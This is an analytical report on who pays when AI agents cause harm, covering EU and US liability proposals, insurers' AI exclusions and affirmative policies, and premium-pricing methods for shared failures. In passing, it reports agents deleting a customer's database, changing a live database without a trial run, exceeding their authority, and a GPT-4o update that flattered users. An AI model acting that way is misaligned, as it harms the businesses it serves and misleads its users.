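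Yet the 3,000 businesses would get nothing from these rules. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. A patient injured because the faulty update disabled a hospital could claim, as could someone who lost family photographs, but a company that lost its customer database could not. The directive also covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Companies may avoid liability for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence.

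The European Commission had planned to help other victims through a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in September 2022. The directive would have made it easier for both people and companies to prove fault under national law. The Future of Life Institute (2023), an American campaign group, wanted strict liability for general-purpose AI instead. It argued that a fault-based system would severely undermine victims' ability to bring cases and provide evidence.

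The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and withdrew it later that year. The 3,000 businesses would therefore have to prove their case under whichever member state's ordinary law applied, including its rules on fault and financial loss. The EU's separate AI Act allows regulators to fine companies, but those fines do not compensate victims.

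### Bills in the US Congress

The closest federal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets a victim of hacking sue over losses of at least $5,000. It generally requires intentional access, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill this gap, but none had become law by early December 2026.

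The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the case of the 3,000 businesses. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. On its face, this would let the businesses sue the developer, the richer company, directly, whatever the deployer had done. How much they recovered would still depend on whether the final law covers financial loss and whether a developer could escape liability by proving that it took care.

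Two Democrats and one Republican are sponsoring the proposal. Their 19 November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), promised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models but did not mention damages for victims. The sponsors released a discussion draft of the full text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Even if Congress passed it quickly, most of its measures would not start for another 18 months.

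The AI LEAD Act is older and more detailed. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes before then. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* describes four grounds for a claim: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability. Developers could not enforce terms in user agreements that waive rights or unreasonably restrict liability.

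Under the text on Congress.wiki, victims claiming defective design must prove that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The standard applies to the design at the time of sale or distribution, so an accident during a developer's internal tests might not qualify.

A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system without permission or intentionally misused it. The deployer could ask the court to dismiss a claim against it if the developer was solvent and subject to the court's jurisdiction, unless the deployer had some liability of its own. In the example, the main defendant would then be the developer, which might be able to pay in full, rather than the deployer, which has $50 million. This could also give the deployer less reason to be careful, even though it decides what the agent may do.

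The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced in October 2026, would divide responsibility differently and covers only hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would be liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage. A faulty update published by mistake might not count as hacking.

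Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would explicitly cover financial harm. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), it would make a developer and deployer jointly and severally liable if both contributed to the harm. Wu reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

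Federal law could also narrow victims' options. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. Victims could be worse off if the federal duty proved weaker than the state rules it replaced.

### Should the law limit developers' liability?

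Some bills would protect developers instead. Illinois's SB 3444 applies when an advanced model helps cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The developer would not be liable if it published the required safety and transparency reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill.

Under this threshold, a developer could owe less for a larger disaster. If the faulty update caused $900 million of property damage, the developer could be liable for ordinary carelessness. If it caused $1.5 billion, and a court accepted that the erased data was property, the developer might owe nothing. Liability would then fall on the deployer, and the victims would bear most of the cost.

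Supporters of such limits hope to get safety information in return. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls immunity a "carrot" that could encourage companies to be open and accept outside audits. A developer that looks for a danger and finds one creates evidence that victims can use against it. Ramakrishnan, who does not want to abolish negligence claims, warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks. This is a serious problem because society relies heavily on developers for that knowledge.

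Whether developers should get liability protection depends on what they must do in return. The text of Illinois's SB 3444 requires a developer to describe "whether and how" it will use third parties to assess the risk of critical harm, so a developer could apparently answer that it will not use any. The RISE Act, a federal proposal from 2025, would require more. VentureBeat reports that developers would have to publish known failure modes and the instructions that shape a model's behaviour, then update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a flaw. They would lose the protection if they missed the deadline or acted recklessly. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use the AI would remain liable to their own clients.

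Legislatures can also require disclosure without giving anything in exchange. Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Where such duties already exist, the public gains very little from granting immunity for publishing a report.

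The other main argument for limits is that liability could stop useful AI from reaching the market. The Institute for Law & AI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This reply is weaker when developers don't collect most of the benefits, which is often the case. Suppose a model creates $10 billion of benefits and $2 billion of unavoidable harm, while its developer earns $1 billion. Society gains $8 billion, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion and keep the model off the market. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes better account of benefits that go to other people.

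That argument supports protecting a developer that took reasonable care, but not SB 3444, which would also protect a careless developer as long as it was not reckless. At the opposite extreme, a model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers of advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, allow class actions and void contracts that force others to indemnify the developer. The institute argues that this would give developers a powerful reason to make their models safe before releasing them.

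## What do insurers cover now, and what do they exclude?

A company that owes damages for an accident its AI agent caused may be insured, but its policy probably does not mention AI. *Silent coverage* pays for AI losses only because nothing in the policy excludes them. *Affirmative coverage* states which AI losses it pays for. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers now carry is silent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the same figure to a study by Trout and colleagues. Three of that study's authors work for Aon, so both sources may be reporting the same estimate.

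### How old policies cover new accidents

Companies buy separate policies for different kinds of loss. *General liability* insurance covers injuries to other people, damage to their property, and certain other wrongs, such as defamation. *Professional liability* insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O), covers mistakes in the services a company provides. Software firms buy a version called technology E&O. *Cyber* insurance covers data breaches and network security failures. *Directors' and officers'* (D&O) insurance protects executives against lawsuits over their decisions.

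These policies can cover an accident without mentioning its cause. National Law Review, a legal news website, gives the example of an AI tool that adds a false note to a patient's record. If a doctor reads the note and misses the error, the patient has an ordinary malpractice claim, and the professional liability policy should pay. If the software itself uses the note to fill in a prescription, the insurer may argue that nobody provided a professional service. Silent coverage is therefore least certain when an agent acts with the least supervision. Cyber policies have a similar weakness. CSIS cites advice, written with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs, that companies should check how their policies define a "user", because a definition limited to employees and contractors might exclude a rogue agent.

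In the earlier example of the faulty update, the deployer's general liability policy might pay for a hospital patient's injuries. It would probably not pay for the data that 3,000 businesses lost, because insurers began removing cover for electronic data from these policies in the 2000s. The businesses would have to rely on the deployer having technology E&O cover that extended to non-customers.

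In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the insurers' think tank the Geneva Association, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries. More than 60% of those at medium and large firms believed that their existing policies covered risks from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Even if they are right, that coverage may end when the policies are next renewed.

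### Why insurers are ending silent coverage

An insurer with silent coverage has taken on a risk without charging for it. According to CSIS, the broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. Insurers often do not know which customers use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025 and found that most answers reflected opinion rather than data, because insurers collected little information on the subject.

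The number of US lawsuits involving generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo, an insurance startup that sells cover against them. The increase began from a low base, and most AI cases so far concern matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination rather than accidents with agents. Even so, an insurer has good reason to worry if claims are rising and it cannot tell its risky customers from its safe ones.

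Excluding AI risks can also help customers keep their other cover. Joe Lam, who helped to write the new standard exclusions, argues in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that without them, an insurer might refuse to cover a customer at all. On this view, a hotel that uses a chatbot is better off with a policy that excludes the chatbot than with no policy, which would also leave it without cover for ordinary accidents such as a guest slipping on the stairs.

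### The new exclusions

Lam works for Verisk, whose subsidiary, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), writes standard policy wording for American insurers. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional forms that an insurer can attach to a policy:

| Form | Policy it changes | Harm it excludes when generative AI is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
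| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability, for harm from goods sold and jobs finished | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" covers wrongs such as defamation. If the deployer's policy included CG 40 47, its insurer could refuse to pay the injured hospital patient's claim, but the claim would still be covered if the policy included only CG 40 48.

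According to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code. A coding agent easily fits that definition. It is less clear whether an agent that only moves money or operates machinery does, although most current agents run on models that generate text. Verisk is considering further optional exclusions that would address agents explicitly.

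Some insurers have written their own, much broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion for D&O, E&O and similar policies applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI "by any person or entity". An insurer could invoke it if a plaintiff merely alleged that AI was involved, or if the AI belonged to a supplier. Hamilton Select's narrower exclusion for professional liability applies only to the policyholder's own use of generative AI.

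Exclusions in errors and omissions (E&O) policies may matter more for AI agents than the ISO exclusions for general liability policies, which already cover little harm to data or money. E&O policies were the most likely to pay for such harm, so an absolute exclusion in them could remove the deployer's main source of cover.

Courts have not yet settled how far any of these exclusions reach. They usually read ambiguous wording against the insurer, and a policyholder could argue that a definition of AI broad enough to include predictive text is ambiguous. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* advises policyholders to worry more about older exclusions for data, technology and professional services than about the AI exclusions, because insurers can already use the older ones against an AI claim.

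### Filed is not the same as in force

American insurers generally file new policy wording with state regulators before they use it. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. That figure counts filings rather than insurers or policies, and one insurer may file the same form in dozens of states. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026.

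Regulators have raised few objections, though the published approval rates differ. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report in The Information, a technology news site, that regulators approved more than 80% of requests. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* says regulators approved just over 41% of filings between January and late April and rejected less than 1%. The lower approval rate probably includes filings still awaiting a decision. If so, regulators approved about 98% of the filings they decided. Their reasons for rejecting exclusions included overly broad wording and poor definitions of AI.

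An insurer with approval to exclude AI may never use the exclusion, or may add it only to policies for customers it considers risky. AIG, one of the largest insurers to have filed, has no current plans to use its exclusion, and a spokesman said the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. In 2025, George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt the forms immediately, which would have helped Testudo's sales. In July 2026, Lam did not know how many insurers were using them, and in November 2026 Bloomberg Law still described the rollout of AI exclusions as "limited".

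Customers may keep AI exclusions limited. In October 2026, Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, warned insurers that it would advise the buyers it represents to avoid any insurer that imposed AI exclusions. The threat is credible as long as some insurers want the business.

The filings are more worrying for large losses. Insurers filed about 40% of their generative AI exclusions for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after an ordinary policy is used up. If a deployer has a $2 million ordinary policy and a $48 million excess policy, and only the excess policy excludes AI, the deployer is still insured for everyday AI mistakes, but its cover for an AI disaster falls from $50 million to $2 million.

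### What affirmative policies pay for

Companies can buy explicit AI cover from a few specialists. PYMNTS reports that standalone AI liability policies have limits of $2 million to $50 million and yearly premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. The policies differ most in their *trigger*, the event that makes the insurer pay.

The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold a policy called aiSure since 2018. Munich Re and the customer agree on a target for the AI system's accuracy or error rate, and Munich Re pays if the system misses it. Its experts examine the system first, and a customer can recover its own losses without waiting for a lawsuit. Coverage goes up to $50 million, according to a company spokesman. This trigger suits frequent, measurable mistakes, such as those of a tool that screens mortgage applications, but may not suit rare, severe failures. If an agent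 publishes a million updates and one is disastrous, its error rate is one in a million, which would meet almost any target.

Testudo's policy instead covers legal claims, and it is *claims-made*, meaning the claims must arrive while the policy is in force. Testudo designed it for businesses that use other companies' generative AI, and it covers their liability for financial loss, injury, property damage, defamation and leaked data. Before its launch in January 2026, Testudo planned to skip lengthy audits and to refuse companies that develop AI or sell it in their products, reasoning that technology E&O policies already cover them. The deployer in the faulty-update example sells an agent, so it could not have bought this policy.

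Cowbell, a cyber insurer, has announced a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents, available from 1 January 2027. According to National Law Review, the policy is triggered by an "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or exposing data. It would cover the customer's own losses, including misdirected transactions and runaway charges for AI use, as well as claims by others. Of the policies described here, this one comes closest to covering the kind of accident that worries deployers.

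Armilla sells policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policies cover claims and legal costs when an AI system performs badly or breaks regulations, with limits of up to $25 million. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which led the study by Trout and colleagues, offers cover of up to $50 million, and its customers include the AI voice company ElevenLabs. In June 2026, the insurer CFC instead added explicit AI cover to seven of its existing types of policy.

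Even affirmative cover comes with conditions. Bloomberg Law reports that some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. A deployer that switched to a newer model without telling its insurer might have no cover for an accident. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Read literally, that could exclude most agents, because even developers cannot fully explain why their models act as they do. AXA XL's addition to its cyber policies covers companies that build or run their own generative models, but it may not cover companies that use a service such as ChatGPT, as most businesses do.

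Policy limits are also small compared with catastrophic losses. Suppose the deployer in the faulty-update example had a $50 million policy that paid out in full. With its own $50 million of assets, it could pay $100 million of the $1.5 billion that the 3,000 businesses lost, or about seven cents per dollar instead of the three it could pay without insurance.

### How much cover do developers have?

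Developers could owe far more than deployers, and their insurance looks small compared with what they could owe. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI* relays a Financial Times report from October 2025 that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, five times that amount, to settle a copyright case, and was using its own money for part of the settlement. The comparison is imperfect because the figures come from two companies, and the copyright case concerned how Anthropic obtained training data rather than anything an agent did. But it shows that settling a single legal dispute can cost more than the cover a leading developer reportedly holds.

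When Anthropic applied to list on the stock market, it also warned prospective shareholders that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies have an incentive to list every conceivable risk in these filings, since investors may sue over one that was left out. But sellers of insurance describe the same shortage. Lewin-Smith says that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

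For now, these companies mostly insure themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered a *captive*, an insurance company that a business sets up and owns to cover its own risks. A captive can set money aside and buy reinsurance, but any loss it keeps still falls on the parent company's shareholders. Self-insurance may be enough for quite large accidents. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's funds on hand at about $131 billion, so it could pay the $1.5 billion in the faulty-update example many times over. But it also has computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, so the money may be gone when victims need it.

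A policy with a low limit can still help a developer by showing investors and regulators that an outsider has examined its systems and is willing to risk money on them. This evidence is weaker if the insurer has risked only $50 million on a company that could cause billions of dollars of harm.

### Is AI insurable?

In 1982, Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, proposed nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. Jia and colleagues applied them to generative AI:

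| Criterion | What insurers need | The difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance | Without systematic testing, it is hard to tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case that insurers can afford | A failure in health care or finance could threaten an insurer's solvency |
| Average loss | Moderate losses in a typical case | Fines and damage to reputation can be large |
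| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate how often they happen | Data are scarce, though this should improve |
| Information | Customers who know little that the insurer does not | Insurers struggle to check a system or how a company manages it |
| Premiums | A price that covers losses and that customers can afford | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small firms |
| Coverage limits | Limits high enough to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
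| Public policy | Cover that fits society's values | AI can produce harmful or biased content |
| Legality | Clear legal rules | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

Jia and colleagues write in their summary that they found the most serious problems with maximum possible loss, average loss and information. CSIS relies on this assessment, but in one passage it names loss frequency instead of average loss. Jia and colleagues expect the problem with loss frequency to ease within a few years.

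The three failures are not equally convincing. CSIS defends the finding on average loss by noting that false content from AI has cost anything from 812 Canadian dollars, in the Air Canada case, to $1.5 billion, in Anthropic's. But its examples include a refund, a copyright settlement and a fraud in which criminals used AI to impersonate executives, and insurers would normally price those risks separately. A wide range of losses also doesn't by itself make a risk uninsurable, since insurers cover fires, which can damage one kitchen or destroy a city.

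Maximum possible loss is more of a problem for the industry than for any single policy. An insurer can cap each policy at $50 million, but it cannot so easily cap its accumulation risk, which is the risk that many policies will have to pay out at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said that insurers could handle one loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one AI provider's mistake, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

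The information problem looks more fundamental. Jia and colleagues found that firms that had suffered severe AI failures were keener on insurance, which is consistent with adverse selection. This pattern also weakens their most encouraging result, that more than two thirds of respondents would pay at least 10% more for cover. They call this willingness "surprisingly high" and urge caution. They also describe their ratings as subjective, and they assessed generative AI in general, from chatbots to image generators, rather than agents that can act.

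### A first step or a lasting gap?

Cyber insurance is a hopeful precedent for AI cover. Specialists began selling cyber policies in the late 1990s, with narrow cover and very low limits, while general insurers gradually excluded digital losses from their ordinary policies. A series of large data breaches between 2013 and 2017 then gave insurers the claims data they needed, and cyber cover became a standard product, although it is disputed whether this made companies more secure. National Law Review predicts that AI insurance will develop the same way, which would make today's exclusions an early stage of a specialist market. CFC's and Cowbell's products suggest that this market is already forming.

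Trout and colleagues doubt that insurers can wait for data again. They report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate it grows 64-fold in two years, so claims from two years ago involve much weaker systems. They still think companies could buy billions of dollars of affirmative cover by 2030 if insurers share data, standards and testing methods. AIUC would profit from such a market, so the forecast deserves some caution, but this does not weaken the argument about old data.

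CSIS draws a further contrast between cyber and AI risk, but it is too sharp. CSIS argues that a cyber breach at one company does not automatically spread to others that use the same software, while a defect in an AI model could affect thousands of companies. Yet cyber losses can also be correlated, as in CSIS's own example of the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. The cyber insurance market survived that outage, so shared failures need not prevent a market for AI insurance either.

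However, they may well limit what that market covers. Trout and colleagues want insurers to sell far more AI cover, but recommend that they exclude accumulation risks that are currently uninsurable, such as losses from the failure of an upstream model provider. Both readings are therefore plausible for different losses. If a deployer's agent publishes a faulty update because the deployer gave it too much authority, a specialist policy might pay up to $50 million. If a defect in the developer's model causes the same accident at 500 deployers, that exclusion could leave all of them without cover.

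## How can insurers price a rare loss that hits many customers at once?

If one cause can hit all of an insurer's customers in the same year, the insurer must keep enough money ready to pay them all. Holding that money can cost many times more than the claims the insurer expects. Nobody knows how likely a shared failure of AI agents is or how many customers it would hit, so insurers have to guess at much of the price.

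### Building a premium

A premium has to cover an insurer's expected losses, its expenses and a *risk load*. The risk load pays investors for *capital*, the money an insurer holds in case claims exceed what it expected. Investors want a yearly return for putting that money at risk, on top of the interest it earns. The risk load is the amount of capital multiplied by that extra return.

In the earlier example, 1,000 deployers each have a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim, so the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. Suppose it wants enough money to cover claims in all but the worst year in 200, the standard in EU insurance law, and its capital costs 8% a year.

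If the accidents are independent, the number of claims will rarely be far from ten. The chance of 19 claims or fewer is just over 99.5%, so the 1-in-200-year loss is about $19 million. Premiums provide $10 million of that, so the insurer needs another $9 million of capital.

Now suppose all 1,000 deployers rely on one model, and only its failure can cause a claim. Each year, the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion and a 99% chance of owing nothing. It still expects to pay $10 million a year, but it needs $990 million of capital.

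| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1-in-200-year loss | $19 million | $1 billion |
| Capital held | $9 million | $990 million |
| Risk load at 8% | $0.7 million | $79.2 million |
| Premium before expenses | $10.7 million | $89.2 million |

Expenses of $3 million would bring the price of each policy to about $13,700 if failures are independent and $92,200 if they share a cause. Few deployers would pay $92,200 to insure against an expected loss of $10,000.

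Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that selling more policies does not make the average claim more predictable when customers share a shock. If failures are independent, the average claim per policy typically differs from its expected value of $10,000 by about $3,100 with 1,000 policies and by about $310 with 100,000. If all failures share one cause, the typical difference is about $99,500 in both cases.

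Most real portfolios lie between these extremes, where the choice of safety standard matters a great deal. Suppose each deployer has a 0.9% chance of its own accident, and the shared model has a 0.1% chance of failing and causing all 1,000 deployers to claim. The expected loss is still about $10 million. But the shared failure is a 1-in-1,000-year event, so a 1-in-200-year standard misses it. The insurer would hold about $8 million of capital, charge about $10.6 million, and go bankrupt if the model failed. The 1-in-250-year natural disaster loss in S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* is slightly stricter, but a test at that level would also miss this failure.

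An insurer can instead look at the average loss across the worst years, which actuaries call *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. In this example, the average loss in the worst 0.5% of years is about $215 million. An insurer holding that much capital would have to charge about $26 million, and its capital would still fall far short of the $1 billion loss.

### Where shared losses come from

The most obvious source of such a loss is a flaw in a model from one of the three dominant providers. The flaw need not be a bug. Trout and colleagues cite a 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o more agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update a week later, after users found that the model flattered them and reinforced their delusions.

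Businesses also depend on the same computing services and software. Three companies provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. Researchers found one vulnerability that affected every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce software. Even without a technical failure, a single court ruling can make thousands of deployers liable for conduct that had seemed safe.

Interactions between agents are harder to foresee. In one experiment that Trout and colleagues describe, two agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it fake. They agreed with each other instead of checking independently, and became overconfident about the security of the system they oversaw. On a larger scale, agents that react to one another could behave like the trading programs that have caused sudden stock market crashes. Trout and colleagues believe no more than fifty people worldwide study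 such failures full-time.

Some features of the market limit the danger. Each provider offers several kinds of model, most application developers keep a backup from another provider, and companies replace much of their AI software every few months, which removes old flaws. A backup is useful in an outage, when the model has visibly stopped, but much less useful when an agent keeps working and produces plausible but wrong results, because the deployer has no reason to switch.

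The $1 billion loss in the example is therefore an extreme case. If the failing provider supplies 30% of the insurer's customers, half of those use the faulty version, and one in five of them gives it a task that exposes the flaw, then 30 deployers claim and the insurer owes $30 million. An insurer that knew these fractions could price the shared loss much more accurately. But according to Trout and colleagues, nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same providers, tools and data.

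### Why not exclude the shared loss?

An insurer can avoid the problem by excluding failures of an upstream model from coverage, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now. Deployers cannot control what their model providers do, so the exclusion would not make deployers less careful. It would also let the insurer charge close to the $10.7 million price. But the deployers would bear the shared loss, or their victims would if the deployers could not pay.

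The exclusion is hard to apply. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer's database. The model misunderstood an instruction, but the deployer had given the agent permission to delete files and had stored the backups where the agent could reach them. Only the deployer's settings are insured, so the insurer will blame the model and the deployer will blame its own settings. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that these causes are often impossible to tell apart without proper technical logs, and that without those logs exclusions would just move the uncertainty from the policy to the claims process.

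Better logs would not settle every dispute, because almost everything an agent does begins with an output from its model. Trout and colleagues count *hallucinations*, false statements a model presents as fact, among the upstream failures insurers could exclude. If courts read such an exclusion broadly, it could remove much of the cover the deployer thought it had bought. An exclusion limited to faults that hit many of a provider's customers at once would fit the purpose better, though an insurer might not know for months how many other customers were affected.

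Insurers can also limit shared losses by capping what they pay for each event, but then they need to define an event. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. A similar dispute could arise if an agent makes the same mistake with 50 customers, costing each $200,000. A policy that pays up to $1 million per event would pay $1 million if the mistakes count as one event and $10 million if they count as 50. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies state whether, for instance, similar errors caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss.

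### Using tests to set prices

Since past claims say little about today's agents, Trout and colleagues propose a formula that relies on tests instead:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Suppose an agent carries out 100,000 tasks a year, one task in a million leads to a claim, and the average claim is $200,000. The expected loss is $20,000. Good safeguards might reduce this by 20%, work in financial services might raise it by 50%, and accumulation risk might add 20%, which brings it to $28,800. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is $32,000.

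An insurer would estimate the probability of a claim by running the agent on tasks like those it will do at work and counting the failures. It could estimate severity by looking at the cost of similar mistakes by people, such as bad financial advice, and by hiring a *red team*, specialists who try to make the agent misbehave. It would measure exposure from the model provider's usage records, much as some car insurers use data on how people drive. A company's revenue is a poor substitute, since one company might use an agent to summarise a few documents while another with the same revenue lets agents handle all its customers.

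The system factor reflects how the agent works, including whether it acts or only recommends, and how good its safeguards are. One safeguard, a design called CaMeL, protects an agent from instructions hidden in the material it reads by keeping the commands it follows separate from that material. The design guarantees this protection, whereas a filter that looks for suspicious text can miss a clever attack. Insurers already give discounts for precautions in other fields, of up to about 40% for nuclear plants and 25% for companies with excellent computer security.

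Unlike past claims, tests can distinguish between two agents built on the same model, and they measure the agent that the deployer is using today. They are much less informative about rare disasters, because an agent that fails once in a million tasks will almost certainly pass a thousand tests. Red teaming shows only the worst failure that the red team found, although Trout and colleagues say it shows how bad a failure could get.

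The accumulation factor is the weakest part of the formula. In the example of 1,000 deployers, it would have to be about 1.07 if failures were independent and 8.9 if they shared a cause, with every other input the same. An insurer cannot learn which figure to use by testing one agent. Trout and colleagues also see the greatest uncertainty in this factor. They think accumulation risk is currently low or manageable through exclusions, but expect that to change quickly.

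They also cite cyber insurance as evidence that careful underwriting improves insurers' results. When ransomware attacks surged in 2020, the gap in claims as a share of premiums between the best and worst quarters of cyber insurers widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. Some of that gap must be luck, because the comparison sorts insurers by their results, not by how carefully they chose customers.

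### Pricing each task from its record

Xu and colleagues propose pricing each task separately. They argue that the same model can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a bank, so an insurer should look at the customer, the task and the record of what the agent did (the *trace*).

Their method first sorts each action in the trace into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment. Fixed rules then score the action on how hard it would be to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain its outcome is, when in the task it happens, and how clearly a loss could be traced back to it. The score for reversibility multiplies all the others, so an action that only reads a file scores zero. A formula turns the scores into a probability of loss, and combines this with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy to give L, the loss the insurer would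 have to pay. The premium is

P = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR₉₅(L)

Here E[L] is the expected loss, θ is a general margin of 5%, CVaR₉₅(L) is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and λ is the charge for those worst cases.

In one example, an agent repairs some code and then changes a company's live database. Eight of its ten actions alter nothing and score zero. The database change, which the agent made without a trial run, scores 0.62 out of 1. The method estimates a 22% chance of a loss and puts the sum at stake at $29,200, so the expected loss is $6,453. With λ at 0.3 and a $50 fee, the premium is $12,324. The study's standard cost for an engineer to review a coding task is $80, so stopping the agent before it changed the database would be far cheaper. The method stops the agent automatically when the chance of loss exceeds 15% and the next action is hard to reverse.

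The example also shows how sensitive the method is to the number of actions it averages. By its own definition, the method should give extra weight to the average of the riskiest fifth of actions, which is two actions in a ten-step task, but the calculation uses only the riskiest one. Averaging the two would reduce the calculated chance of loss to about 13%, and the agent would have gone ahead.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks. When every customer was charged the same price, that price differed from the true expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, compared with $569 for prices based on traces. Under the uniform price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial companies underpaid by up to $55,000. This would probably lead to adverse selection, in which low-risk customers leave and the insurer is left with the riskier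 ones.

They then applied the method to 1,000 real traces of coding agents from a dataset called SWE-smith. Accurate prices alone did nothing to reduce losses, but using the same scores to decide when to step in did:

| Policy | Tasks interrupted | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Never interrupt | None | About $11,000 |
| Interrupt every use of a dangerous tool | 25.7% | $5,018 |
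| Interrupt when the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |
| Follow the advice of a panel of AI reviewers | 51.3% | About $3,100 |

The most useful result for tail risk is that better information about each task did not keep the simulated insurers solvent. With λ at 0.3, premiums covered claims and administrative costs in only 23.8% of simulated portfolios. Raising λ to 1 increased this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover. Under a rival pricing method without a proper charge for tail risk, the figures were 1.7% and 4.5%. The simulated insurers had no outside capital or reinsurance, so real insurers would do better, but they would have to pay for both.

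The accuracy figures deserve much less confidence. The simulation created each trace from the true probability of failure plus random noise, so the traces were bound to be informative. On the real traces, the "true" losses came from the same rules that set the prices. The simulated losses are also implausibly large. A financial task has a 15% chance of causing a loss that averages $501,000, so a company that ran 1,000 such tasks would expect to lose about $75 million.

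The method does less well at predicting real outcomes. Given one coding task that failed and one that succeeded, it ranks the failed task as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss and 68% for a trained neural network. An expert accepted 295 of 300 risk labels unchanged, but the expert saw them already filled in. The expert fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in only 54% of cases.

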